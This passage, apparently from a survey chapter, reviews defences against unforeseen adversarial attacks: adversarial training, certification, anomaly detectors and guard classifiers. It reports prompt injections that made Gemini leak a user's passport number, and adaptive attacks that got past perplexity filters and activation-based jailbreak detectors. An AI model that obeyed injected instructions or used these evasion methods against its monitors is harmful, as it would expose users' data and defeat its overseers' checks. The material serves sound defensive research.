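The benchmark also includes versions of the same distortions with random settings instead of worst-case ones. A normally trained ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of these images correctly, compared with 43.2% for the $L_2$-trained network and 40.6% for the $L_\infty$-trained one. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on random distortions, although it had raised accuracy on optimised ones. A developer worried about ordinary bad weather might be better off without it.

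### When more training on one attack reduces coverage

In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that training against larger $L_\infty$ changes can harm robustness to other kinds of attack. They trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on several kinds of attack at six strengths each.

Their score compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training on the test attack, so a score of 100 would mean leaving the attack out of training had not reduced accuracy. The last column averages six attacks that the $L_\infty$ models were not trained on. These scores are not comparable with UA2.

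| $\varepsilon$ in $L_\infty$ training | Clean accuracy | Score on $L_\infty$ attacks | Score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As $\varepsilon$ increases to 4, the scores on $L_\infty$ attacks and on the other attacks both rise. Between 4 and 16, the $L_\infty$ score rises another 17 points while the other falls by about five. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network begins to fit the $L_\infty$ distortions closely, which makes it less robust to other attacks.

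The 2023 figures don't show this reversal. ResNet-50's UA2 rose from 7.9% to 10.0% when the training $\varepsilon$ increased from 4 to 8. But those figures stop at 8, and the decline in the earlier experiment was clear only beyond that point. The two experiments also used different attacks and scoring. The turning point probably depends on the network and the attacks, and a developer can't find it by testing on $L_\infty$ attacks alone, because those results keep improving well past it.

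### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of attack, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. In one version of the method, the developer builds an attacked copy of each image for every perturbation set $S_1, \dots, S_K$ and trains on whichever copy has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\; \max_{x' \in S_k(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

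This is ordinary adversarial training on the union of the sets. In the linear example, it would give the fifty-weight classifier a better value than the single-weight one, because the union includes the total-budget attack.

Training against more attacks takes more computation, since each needs its own search, and evaluation also gets harder. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so their robust accuracies might fall under a more thorough search.

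It is also unclear how much the extra training helps against attacks still missing from the list. Kang and colleagues trained networks on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks together, which took twice the computation of $L_2$ training alone. The best score on the six other attacks went from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding $L_1$ or image-warping attacks to $L_\infty$ training did not help much either. The resulting networks tended to do worse against the added attack than networks trained on that attack alone.

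A method by Madaan and colleagues, which trains a second network to generate useful noise for several kinds of attack, did better. It reached a UA2 of 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues give 21.4% as the best result of ordinary adversarial training in their main text, but their full table includes an $L_\infty$-trained network at 39.8%. Compared with that network, the method gains about 11 points, which is substantial but smaller than the 30-point gain implied by the main text.

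Adding non-adversarial variety to the training images can also help. Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images, to $L_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10. This raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix without adversarial training reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, so neither technique alone explains the combined result.

All these methods make the list of covered changes longer or more varied, but the developer still writes the list.

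### Measuring distance by how different images look

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020 to replace the list with a single broader set, made up of all the images that look similar enough to the original. Nobody has an exact formula for how similar two images look to a person, so their method, *perceptual adversarial training*, estimates it from the hidden activations of an image classifier. If $\phi(x)$ stands for those activations, the set is roughly

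$$S_\phi(x) = \{\,x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values but hardly changes how it looks. The shift would be small under a good perceptual distance. The set of images within a small distance of the original would then also include slight warps, recolourings and noise, without anyone having to specify each type of change.

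Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes. The perceptually trained network had 26.2% accuracy on unseen attacks (UA2) and 75.0% on clean images. In the main text, they compare its UA2 with 22.6% for the best network from ordinary adversarial training, but their full table includes an $L_2$-trained network with a UA2 of 25.0% and clean accuracy of 71.6%. Perceptual training was better on both measures, though by only about one point on unseen attacks.

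The approach depends on how well the estimate matches human vision, and the estimate comes from a neural network of the kind that adversarial inputs fool. The approach also doesn't help against attacks that people can plainly see. A road sign with stickers on it looks very different from a clean one, so it lies outside the set unless $\varepsilon$ is very large, and the set would then also include images that really do show something else.

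### A theory of unforeseen attackers

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask when robustness should carry over to attacks left out of training. They distinguish the source threat model, which the developer trains on, from a stronger target threat model, which the attacker uses and the developer doesn't know. They then bound how much worse the classifier can do on the target than on the source.

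The bound depends on what they call *variation*. Let $h$ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, before the last step turns the features into a class. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set $S$ is the largest difference in features between two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

$$V(h,S) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in S(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|\Big]$$

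If the features hardly move anywhere in the target set, the last step receives almost the same numbers whatever the attacker does, so its answer can't change much. Dai and colleagues therefore add $\lambda V(h,S)$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training penalises wrong answers in $S$. The added term also penalises features that move a lot without yet producing a wrong answer.

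The developer can compute the variation only over the source set, and it can be very different under an unseen attack. In the linear example, with the score itself as the feature, the classifier with fifty weights and the single-weight classifier both have a variation of 0.1 under the per-feature attack. Under the total-budget attack, the fifty-weight classifier has a variation of 0.04 and the single-weight classifier has a variation of 2.0. Reducing variation on the source set helps only if the unseen attack moves the features in related ways. Latent adversarial training depends on a similar condition.

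*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* describes training a small network on CIFAR-10 against $L_2$ attacks, with penalties of different strengths. The last column counts an image as correct only if no attack in the test suite fooled the network.

| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the $L_2$ attack | Accuracy under all attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
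| 0.25 | 87.49% | 68.66% | 6.11% |
| 0.5 | 85.75% | 68.93% | 9.25% |

The penalty clearly helps, and it lowers clean accuracy by less than three points. But even the best of the three networks fails on more than 90% of the images when the attacker can try every attack in the suite. Some unseen attacks were hardly a threat even without the penalty. Without it, adding a recolouring attack to the $L_2$ attack lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 66.52%. A developer who tested the network only against recolouring would have learned very little about its resistance to the other attacks.

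Combining the penalty with perceptual training gave the best result among the methods Kaufmann and colleagues compared on 100 ImageNet classes. UA2 rose from 26.2% to 29.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%.

### What a certificate covers

The results so far all come from attacks that somebody ran. *Certified robustness* instead relies on a proof that no input within a stated distance of $x$ changes the model's answer. Within that distance, the proof covers unseen attacks completely, because it holds for every search method, including those nobody has invented yet. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness falls well short of making a model secure.

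Randomised smoothing is a common way to get a certificate. The system adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_0$ be a cautious estimate of that answer's share of the copies, $p_1$ a cautious estimate of the runner-up's share, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. With high probability, no change with an $L_2$ size below

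$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - \Phi^{-1}(p_1)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shares are 90% and 10%, then $r$ is about 0.64.

This guarantee is for $L_2$ distance, and it becomes much weaker when the attacker works under an $L_\infty$ limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Changing each by $e$ gives an $L_2$ distance of $e\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55e$, which reaches the certified radius of 0.64 when $e$ is about 0.012. That is a change of 3 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255, well below the 8 that the standard tests allow. For a typical ImageNet input, with about 150,000 numbers, the certificate covers less than half a step on that scale. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting between norms.

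Many realistic changes are not small in any of these norms. Rotating an image slightly can change most of its pixel values by a large amount, so the usual certificates are unlikely to cover it. Researchers have begun to certify other sets of changes, such as limited numbers of edits to a sequence, but each certificate still covers only its declared set.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. A classifier that labelled every image a frog would receive a certificate for every image. If an attacker alters an image before it reaches the system, the system may certify the wrong class, so certificates don't separate attacked inputs from clean ones. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which nearby inputs are not worth trying.

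Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. The case for a partial guarantee seems right when the declared set matches what attackers can do, for example when they can add faint noise to a signal but can't otherwise change it. The case is weak for road signs or faces, which attackers can change in other ways.

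### Malware detectors

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested whether robustness extends to attacks left out of training, using Windows malware. The detector converts each program file into an image and classifies the image, and its operators update it monthly with new samples.

Li and colleagues attacked the detector in two ways. PGD uses full access to the model and changes the pixels of the image, so the result need not correspond to any working program. MalGuise changes the program itself, keeps it working and uses only the detector's score. They trained some versions of the detector on PGD and others on MalGuise, and attacked all of them with both. The table gives the results for four versions, averaged over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The success rates cover only malware that every version had caught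 before the attack.

| Training | PGD success, $\varepsilon = 8$ | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training on MalGuise more than halved that attack's success rate but did not help against PGD. The six versions trained on PGD let through between 10.2% and 15.0% of MalGuise attacks. The undefended detector let through 12.9%, and its rate varied from month to month with a standard deviation of nearly nine points, so the apparent benefit in the third row is too small to rely on.

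The training failed even against the same kind of attack when the attack had a larger budget. The version trained on PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 let through 3.2% of attacks of that size and 75.9% of attacks with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. Li and colleagues conclude that a model is robust only relative to a particular threat.

The exact figures warrant caution. PGD on the image may be an attack that no malware author could carry out. MalGuise was also unusually weak against this detector before PGD training, which left the training less room to show a benefit. Against a different detector that Li and colleagues used as a check, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time. Still, a defender who borrows PGD training from image recognition needs it to stop altered programs that actually run, and in this study it didn't do so reliably.

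### Prompt injections against Gemini

An attack on a language model can be new in several ways. It might use a familiar technique to abuse a tool that the developer left out of training, or it might use an unfamiliar technique. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested the new-tool case. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections that misused various tools, including an email function, but kept a calendar function out of the training data. The tests also used new conversations and private details.

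Shi and colleagues attacked the finished model with the same three automated attackers, TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, that had helped to produce its training data. They tested the models without the additional safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products. In the tests below, an attack succeeded if the model used the function to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

| Automated attacker | Email, in training: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, withheld: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
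|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points for both the email function and the calendar function, so on average the training carried over fully to the withheld tool. The results for individual attacks are much less reassuring, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Beam Search, which produces odd strings of tokens, stopped working on both tools. TAP, which writes its injections in ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time on the withheld tool.

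One possible explanation is that the model learned to ignore strange-looking text anywhere, but to resist plausible instructions mostly in settings like those in the training data. The experiment can't confirm this, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in more than its adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general capability made it more susceptible to injections in natural language, which would hide some of the benefit of adversarial training.

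They also tested both models on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, covering five tools that were all absent from the adversarial training. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. This drop could overstate how well robustness transfers to unfamiliar tools, because the injections were tuned to the older model. The 94.6% in the table comes from injections that TAP developed against Gemini 2.5 itself, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without such tests they would have thought the model more robust than it was.

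## Detecting single inputs that look abnormal

Unlike adversarial training, anomaly detection doesn't require examples of attacks. The defender collects normal inputs, works out what they have in common, and flags whatever doesn't fit. If a new kind of attack looks unusual, an anomaly detector can catch it the first time anyone uses it.

Signature matching checks inputs for signs of known attacks instead of comparing them with normal inputs. A traditional virus scanner, for example, searches each new file for fragments of known malicious files. A match is strong evidence of an attack, and the analyst can see which attack it is. But the scanner has no fragments from unseen attacks, and an attacker can often change a known fragment to avoid a match. Anomaly detection can flag unseen attacks, but the analyst learns only that the input is unusual.

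A defender could also train a detector on labelled attacks, but would again have to choose which attacks to include. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes an earlier detector of this kind. It mistook many normal images for attacks when trained on slight alterations, and missed slight alterations when trained on large ones. Meng and Chen therefore modelled only normal images.

Each of the four detectors below computes a score for the input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The defender can set this threshold using only normal inputs.

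### Distance in feature space

An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before choosing a class. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of every class is suspicious. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which in squared form is

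$$D(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \,\Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features and $\mu_c$ is its average over the training images of class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.

Suppose an image has two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, that usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One image is 2 above average on both. Another is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second. Both are equally far from the average in a straight line, but the first has $D = 4.2$ and the second has $D = 80$. If the features follow a bell curve, 99% of normal images have a $D$ below 9.2. A threshold there would flag only the second image, because its combination of features is unusual even though neither feature is very unusual by itself.

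Lee and colleagues computed this distance at several layers of the network and took a weighted sum of the results. They chose the weights using examples of abnormal inputs, so their detector depended partly on attack data. They then tested the detector with weights chosen using examples from a single attack, FGSM. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

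| Attack in the test | Weights chosen on the same attack | Weights chosen on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| CW | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The detector worked well on two of the three withheld attacks. BIM is an easy case because it repeats FGSM in small steps. The detector did much worse on DeepFool, which works differently. An older detector in the same comparison saw its score on BIM fall from 0.823 to 0.162 when its developers had only FGSM examples. A score of 0.162 is worse than chance, and means that the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

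### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. If the defender trains it only on normal images, it learns to rebuild those well and should do worse on anything else. The score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p$$

The survey *Security Matters* (2018) explains that the threshold comes from a separate set of normal images. Meng and Chen used two versions of the score, based on the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms. They found the score effective against attacks that cause large reconstruction errors but less effective when the errors are small.

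The autoencoder's reconstruction error may be small when the attacker's noise is faint. If the autoencoder removes the noise completely and returns the clean image, the difference between input and output is just the noise, which is at most 8 per pixel in the standard test. If its error on normal photographs is typically 10 per pixel, the attacked image won't stand out. One remedy is to compare the classifier's answers on the input and the rebuilt image, since a faint change in pixels can cause a large change in the answer.

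### Disagreement after simplifying the input

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, made that comparison without an autoencoder. Their detector simplifies the image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and then runs the same classifier on both versions. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, the score is

$$s(x) = \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$$

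The detector scores an input by adding up the absolute changes in all the classifier's probabilities when the input is simplified. The score ranges from 0, when the probabilities don't change, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before simplification and a different class after. Because different simplifications undo different attacks, the detector tries several and keeps the highest score.

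For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at about 1.14, a value exceeded by no more than 5% of the normal images in their training set. The four images below are invented, and each answer in a pair lists the probabilities of frog, truck and everything else.

| Image | Original answer | Answer after squeezing | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.16 | No |
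| Frog altered to look like a truck | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.18, 0.04 | 1.54 | Yes |
| Frog altered more strongly | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.66, 0.04 | 0.58 | No |
| Harmless frog hidden among leaves | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.65 | 1.20 | Yes |

In the second row, the attack depended on fine detail that squeezing removed. The stronger attack in the third row survived squeezing, so the system accepted the wrong label. The image in the last row was clean, but the classifier needed the fine detail to recognise the frog.

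The detector was tested against eleven existing attacks, none of them designed to evade it. Overall, it caught 98% of the successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 21% of FGSM attacks and 55% of BIM attacks, which were among the oldest in the test. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector missed these attacks because they make larger changes, as in the third row of the example.

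The averages also slightly overstate how well the method detects unseen attacks. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only normal images, but they chose the combination of simplifications that worked best against the attacks in the study, which a defender who had never seen those attacks couldn't have done.

No detector was best on every dataset. Xu and colleagues found that, at equal false alarm rates, MagNet caught 96% of the successful attacks on handwritten digits and feature squeezing caught 79%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 62%.

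### Perplexity of text

For text, the usual anomaly score is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words in front of it. If a text has $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Some automated jailbreaks contain strings of apparent nonsense, which have very high perplexity. A filter can refuse any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

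Because perplexity is an average, a long ordinary text can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 20 nonsensical ones with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. A windowed filter scores each short stretch of text separately, so it would detect the nonsensical passage by its perplexity of 5,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both kinds of filter on jailbreaks produced by an optimiser that ignored perplexity. Both filters caught every jailbreak and let through every unaltered prompt in AdvBench. But AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests, so this doesn't show how often the filters would block ordinary users' prompts.

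In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, Shi and colleagues found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against Beam Search, an attack that produces odd strings of tokens, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces injections people can read. The filter would mainly protect the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 against an attack it already resists.

### Attacks that look normal

All four detectors rely on attacks looking abnormal by the defender's chosen measure. A natural way to define "normal" is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is, and flag the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this approach on images of an entirely different kind from the training data. They scored images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means that the model assigns the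 image a higher probability.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model assigned higher probability to the foreign images than to new images of the kind it had trained on. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the gap in the first row comes to about 3,300 bits, and each bit doubles the probability. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with two other types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles than to new house numbers.

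Part of their explanation is that the house-number images vary less. A biased coin shows how low variation can mislead a detector. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although a normal run has about 600 heads. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads as normal.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. On the same pair of collections, the feature distance of Lee and colleagues flagged 96% of the house numbers and 5% of normal CIFAR-10 images when they tuned it on examples of house numbers. When they tuned it on FGSM attacks instead, it flagged 76% of the house numbers, which is the more relevant figure for a defender who doesn't know what kind of abnormal input to expect.

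Attackers can also make their prompts look normal. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports automatically generated jailbreaks with perplexity similar to that of harmless prompts, so a simple perplexity threshold would be unlikely to catch them. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated natural prompts from those produced by an attack not designed to evade it. An adaptive attack then produced prompts with perplexity well below that of natural ones.

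A defender could respond by flagging suspiciously low perplexity too, which would also catch the 1,000 heads, but this would not stop prompts with ordinary perplexity. In the 2023 tests, attackers who knew about the defence almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% of their attacks got past the windowed one.

### Harmless inputs that look abnormal

Rare inputs are often harmless. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling it as "goodd" keeps the meaning and raises the perplexity to 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 500 would block only the misspelling. Such filters can also block harmless computer code, unusual names and languages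 that were rare in the model's training data.

Network security researchers had already met this difficulty. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why operators used so few of the many anomaly detectors published for computer networks, when machine learning was doing well in product recommendations and spam filtering. They argued that finding attacks on a network is a different kind of problem.

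Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only normal examples, and these must cover everything normal for it to draw a reliable boundary. Such coverage is very hard to achieve for network traffic, because its volume and mix can change greatly within hours for harmless reasons, and faulty software constantly produces strange but innocent traffic.

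Mistakes are also a bigger problem in network monitoring than in product recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a bad recommendation costs a shop almost nothing. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between detecting a departure from past traffic and telling the operator whether somebody is attacking. Suitable test data was scarce too, because companies rarely share their traffic.

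Sommer and Paxson advised developers of anomaly detectors to look for a narrow class of attack and to understand why it should differ from normal activity. That advice makes sense, but it weakens the original appeal of anomaly detection, because there is less reason to expect a detector built around one kind of attack to catch others.

Their objections apply at least as strongly to a chat assistant that accepts any text from anyone. The threshold can be wrong even for image detectors, which have an easier job. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on ImageNet and got 8.3% on other images from the same collection. Live traffic also changes over time, so an operator can't assume a rate measured once will hold.

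### Attackers who target the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-evaluated ten image detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Even when the attacker didn't know the detector existed, six were much less effective than their developers believed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

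None of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial inputs were specific to particular attacks. Such a property can disappear once an attacker has a reason to avoid it.

Feature squeezing came out at about the same time and had a similar history. Xu and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits against an adaptive attack that other researchers had written. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when it could change the image without limit, but many of the resulting images were unrecognisable. It succeeded 1% of the time when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.3. Choosing at random how to simplify each image reduced the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for the randomness raised it to 47%.

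*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with very little visible distortion.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difference in difficulty between noticing that an image is suspicious and working out what it originally showed is smaller than it looks. Researchers may just not have found the right detector yet, but this result suggests that finding one is harder than it seems.

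The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. The classifier is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and if, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Rejecting the clean image counts as a mistake, so the classifier can't succeed by rejecting everything.

Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, giving $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works as follows:

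1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$. Any label the detector gives within that distance of $x$ is correct.

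Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The new classifier would be far too slow to run, because searching all those images is infeasible for a deep network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and as far as researchers know, robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than by computation per image. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim of robust detection at $\varepsilon$ should be as surprising as a claim of robust classification at $\varepsilon/2$.

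He compared the published results of 14 detectors with the best classifiers of the time. Twelve of the results, including those for two of the detectors above, implied a classifier far better than any that existed. He treated results against fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, which is generous to the detectors, but readers often interpret such results that way.

| Detector | Implied robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance |
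|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 20$ | at least 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues, ImageNet, $L_2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ | at least 67% | 54% |

Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the first row plausible. It implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at an $\varepsilon$ of 10, whereas RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model reached 73.71% at an $\varepsilon$ of 8, which is an easier test. Another detector on the list was claimed to be robust to changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace one digit with another.

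The theorem shows that detection isn't an easy way around the difficulty of robust classification, unless very slow computation turns out to help a great deal. It doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible. Letting a model reject inputs may still be worthwhile, because it roughly doubles the perturbation distance a defence covers. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier Tramèr compared reached 39% guaranteed robustness at an $\varepsilon$ of 4, and a detector reached 37% at an $\varepsilon$ of 8.

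The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, since it adds two steps of $\varepsilon/2$. The usual measure of a sticker, the size of the patch it covers, doesn't satisfy it. For jailbreaks, there is no agreed limit on how far the attacker may move from an original prompt. The theorem applies to the worst attack within the limit, so a detector can still catch attackers who don't adapt, which may be most of them. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that look at a user's earlier queries as well as the current one.

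### A jailbreak detector tested in both ways

Detectors for language models increasingly measure the model's activations instead of the text. One such detector, JBShield, flags a prompt only if the activations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its developers attacked it themselves and reported a success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used an adaptive attack that succeeded 46% of the time on average against Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and 53% in the strongest setting. They then built another detector that uses activations.

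A detector called RTV relies on earlier research showing that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. RTV measures how closely the activations match this direction at several layers and several positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance between those numbers and the ones recorded for ordinary prompts, both harmless and openly harmful, since jailbreaks tend to resemble neither kind.

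The defender needs no jailbreaks to set up RTV. RTV achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated JBShield. Derya and Sunar then designed an attack that used full knowledge of how RTV works. The best version succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

Derya and Sunar suggest that RTV might hold up better than other detectors because it gives an attacker two conflicting aims. To make the model comply, the attacker must weaken its refusal signal, but to get past the detector, the attacker must keep that signal as it would be for a harmless prompt. An ordinary Mahalanobis detector on raw activations doesn't create this conflict. Derya and Sunar note that Bailey and colleagues had already bypassed detectors of that type, even though those detectors monitor thousands of numbers instead of 15.

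The 0.99 is weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it appears. Although RTV used no jailbreaks for calibration, its designers chose what to measure after studying the attack they then tested it on. Both results also cover only one family of attacks, which add machine-optimised strings to a request, and fluent jailbreaks may affect the activations differently. The 7% was reported by the detector's own designers, and JBShield's designers likewise reported 0% before somebody else attacked it.

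## Classifiers and activation probes that screen language-model traffic

Most guard classifiers look for harmful content, whereas the detectors in the last section look for unusual inputs. Jailbreaks vary widely, but somebody who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs the reply to contain them, whatever prompt produced it. A classifier that recognises those instructions therefore has a chance of stopping a jailbreak that nobody has seen before.

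Screening only works for harms that the developer has defined in advance, so a classifier for chemical weapons won't catch fraud. It can also miss harmful content if an attacker asks the model to disguise its answer. And because the classifier is a trained model, it may have learned the typical wording of its training examples instead of their meaning, in which case it has the same weakness as adversarial training.

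### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains such classifiers without waiting for real attacks. The developers write a "constitution", which lists in plain language what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the content to block includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The content to allow includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions a chemical. The rest of the process is mostly automatic:

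1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks to them.
4. A language model that has been given descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
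5. The developers add harmless text from outside contractors and fine-tune language models on the whole collection.

To cover a new kind of harm, the developers edit the constitution and rerun the process. Known jailbreaks still shape the training data in steps 3 and 4, so the method doesn't rely on content alone.

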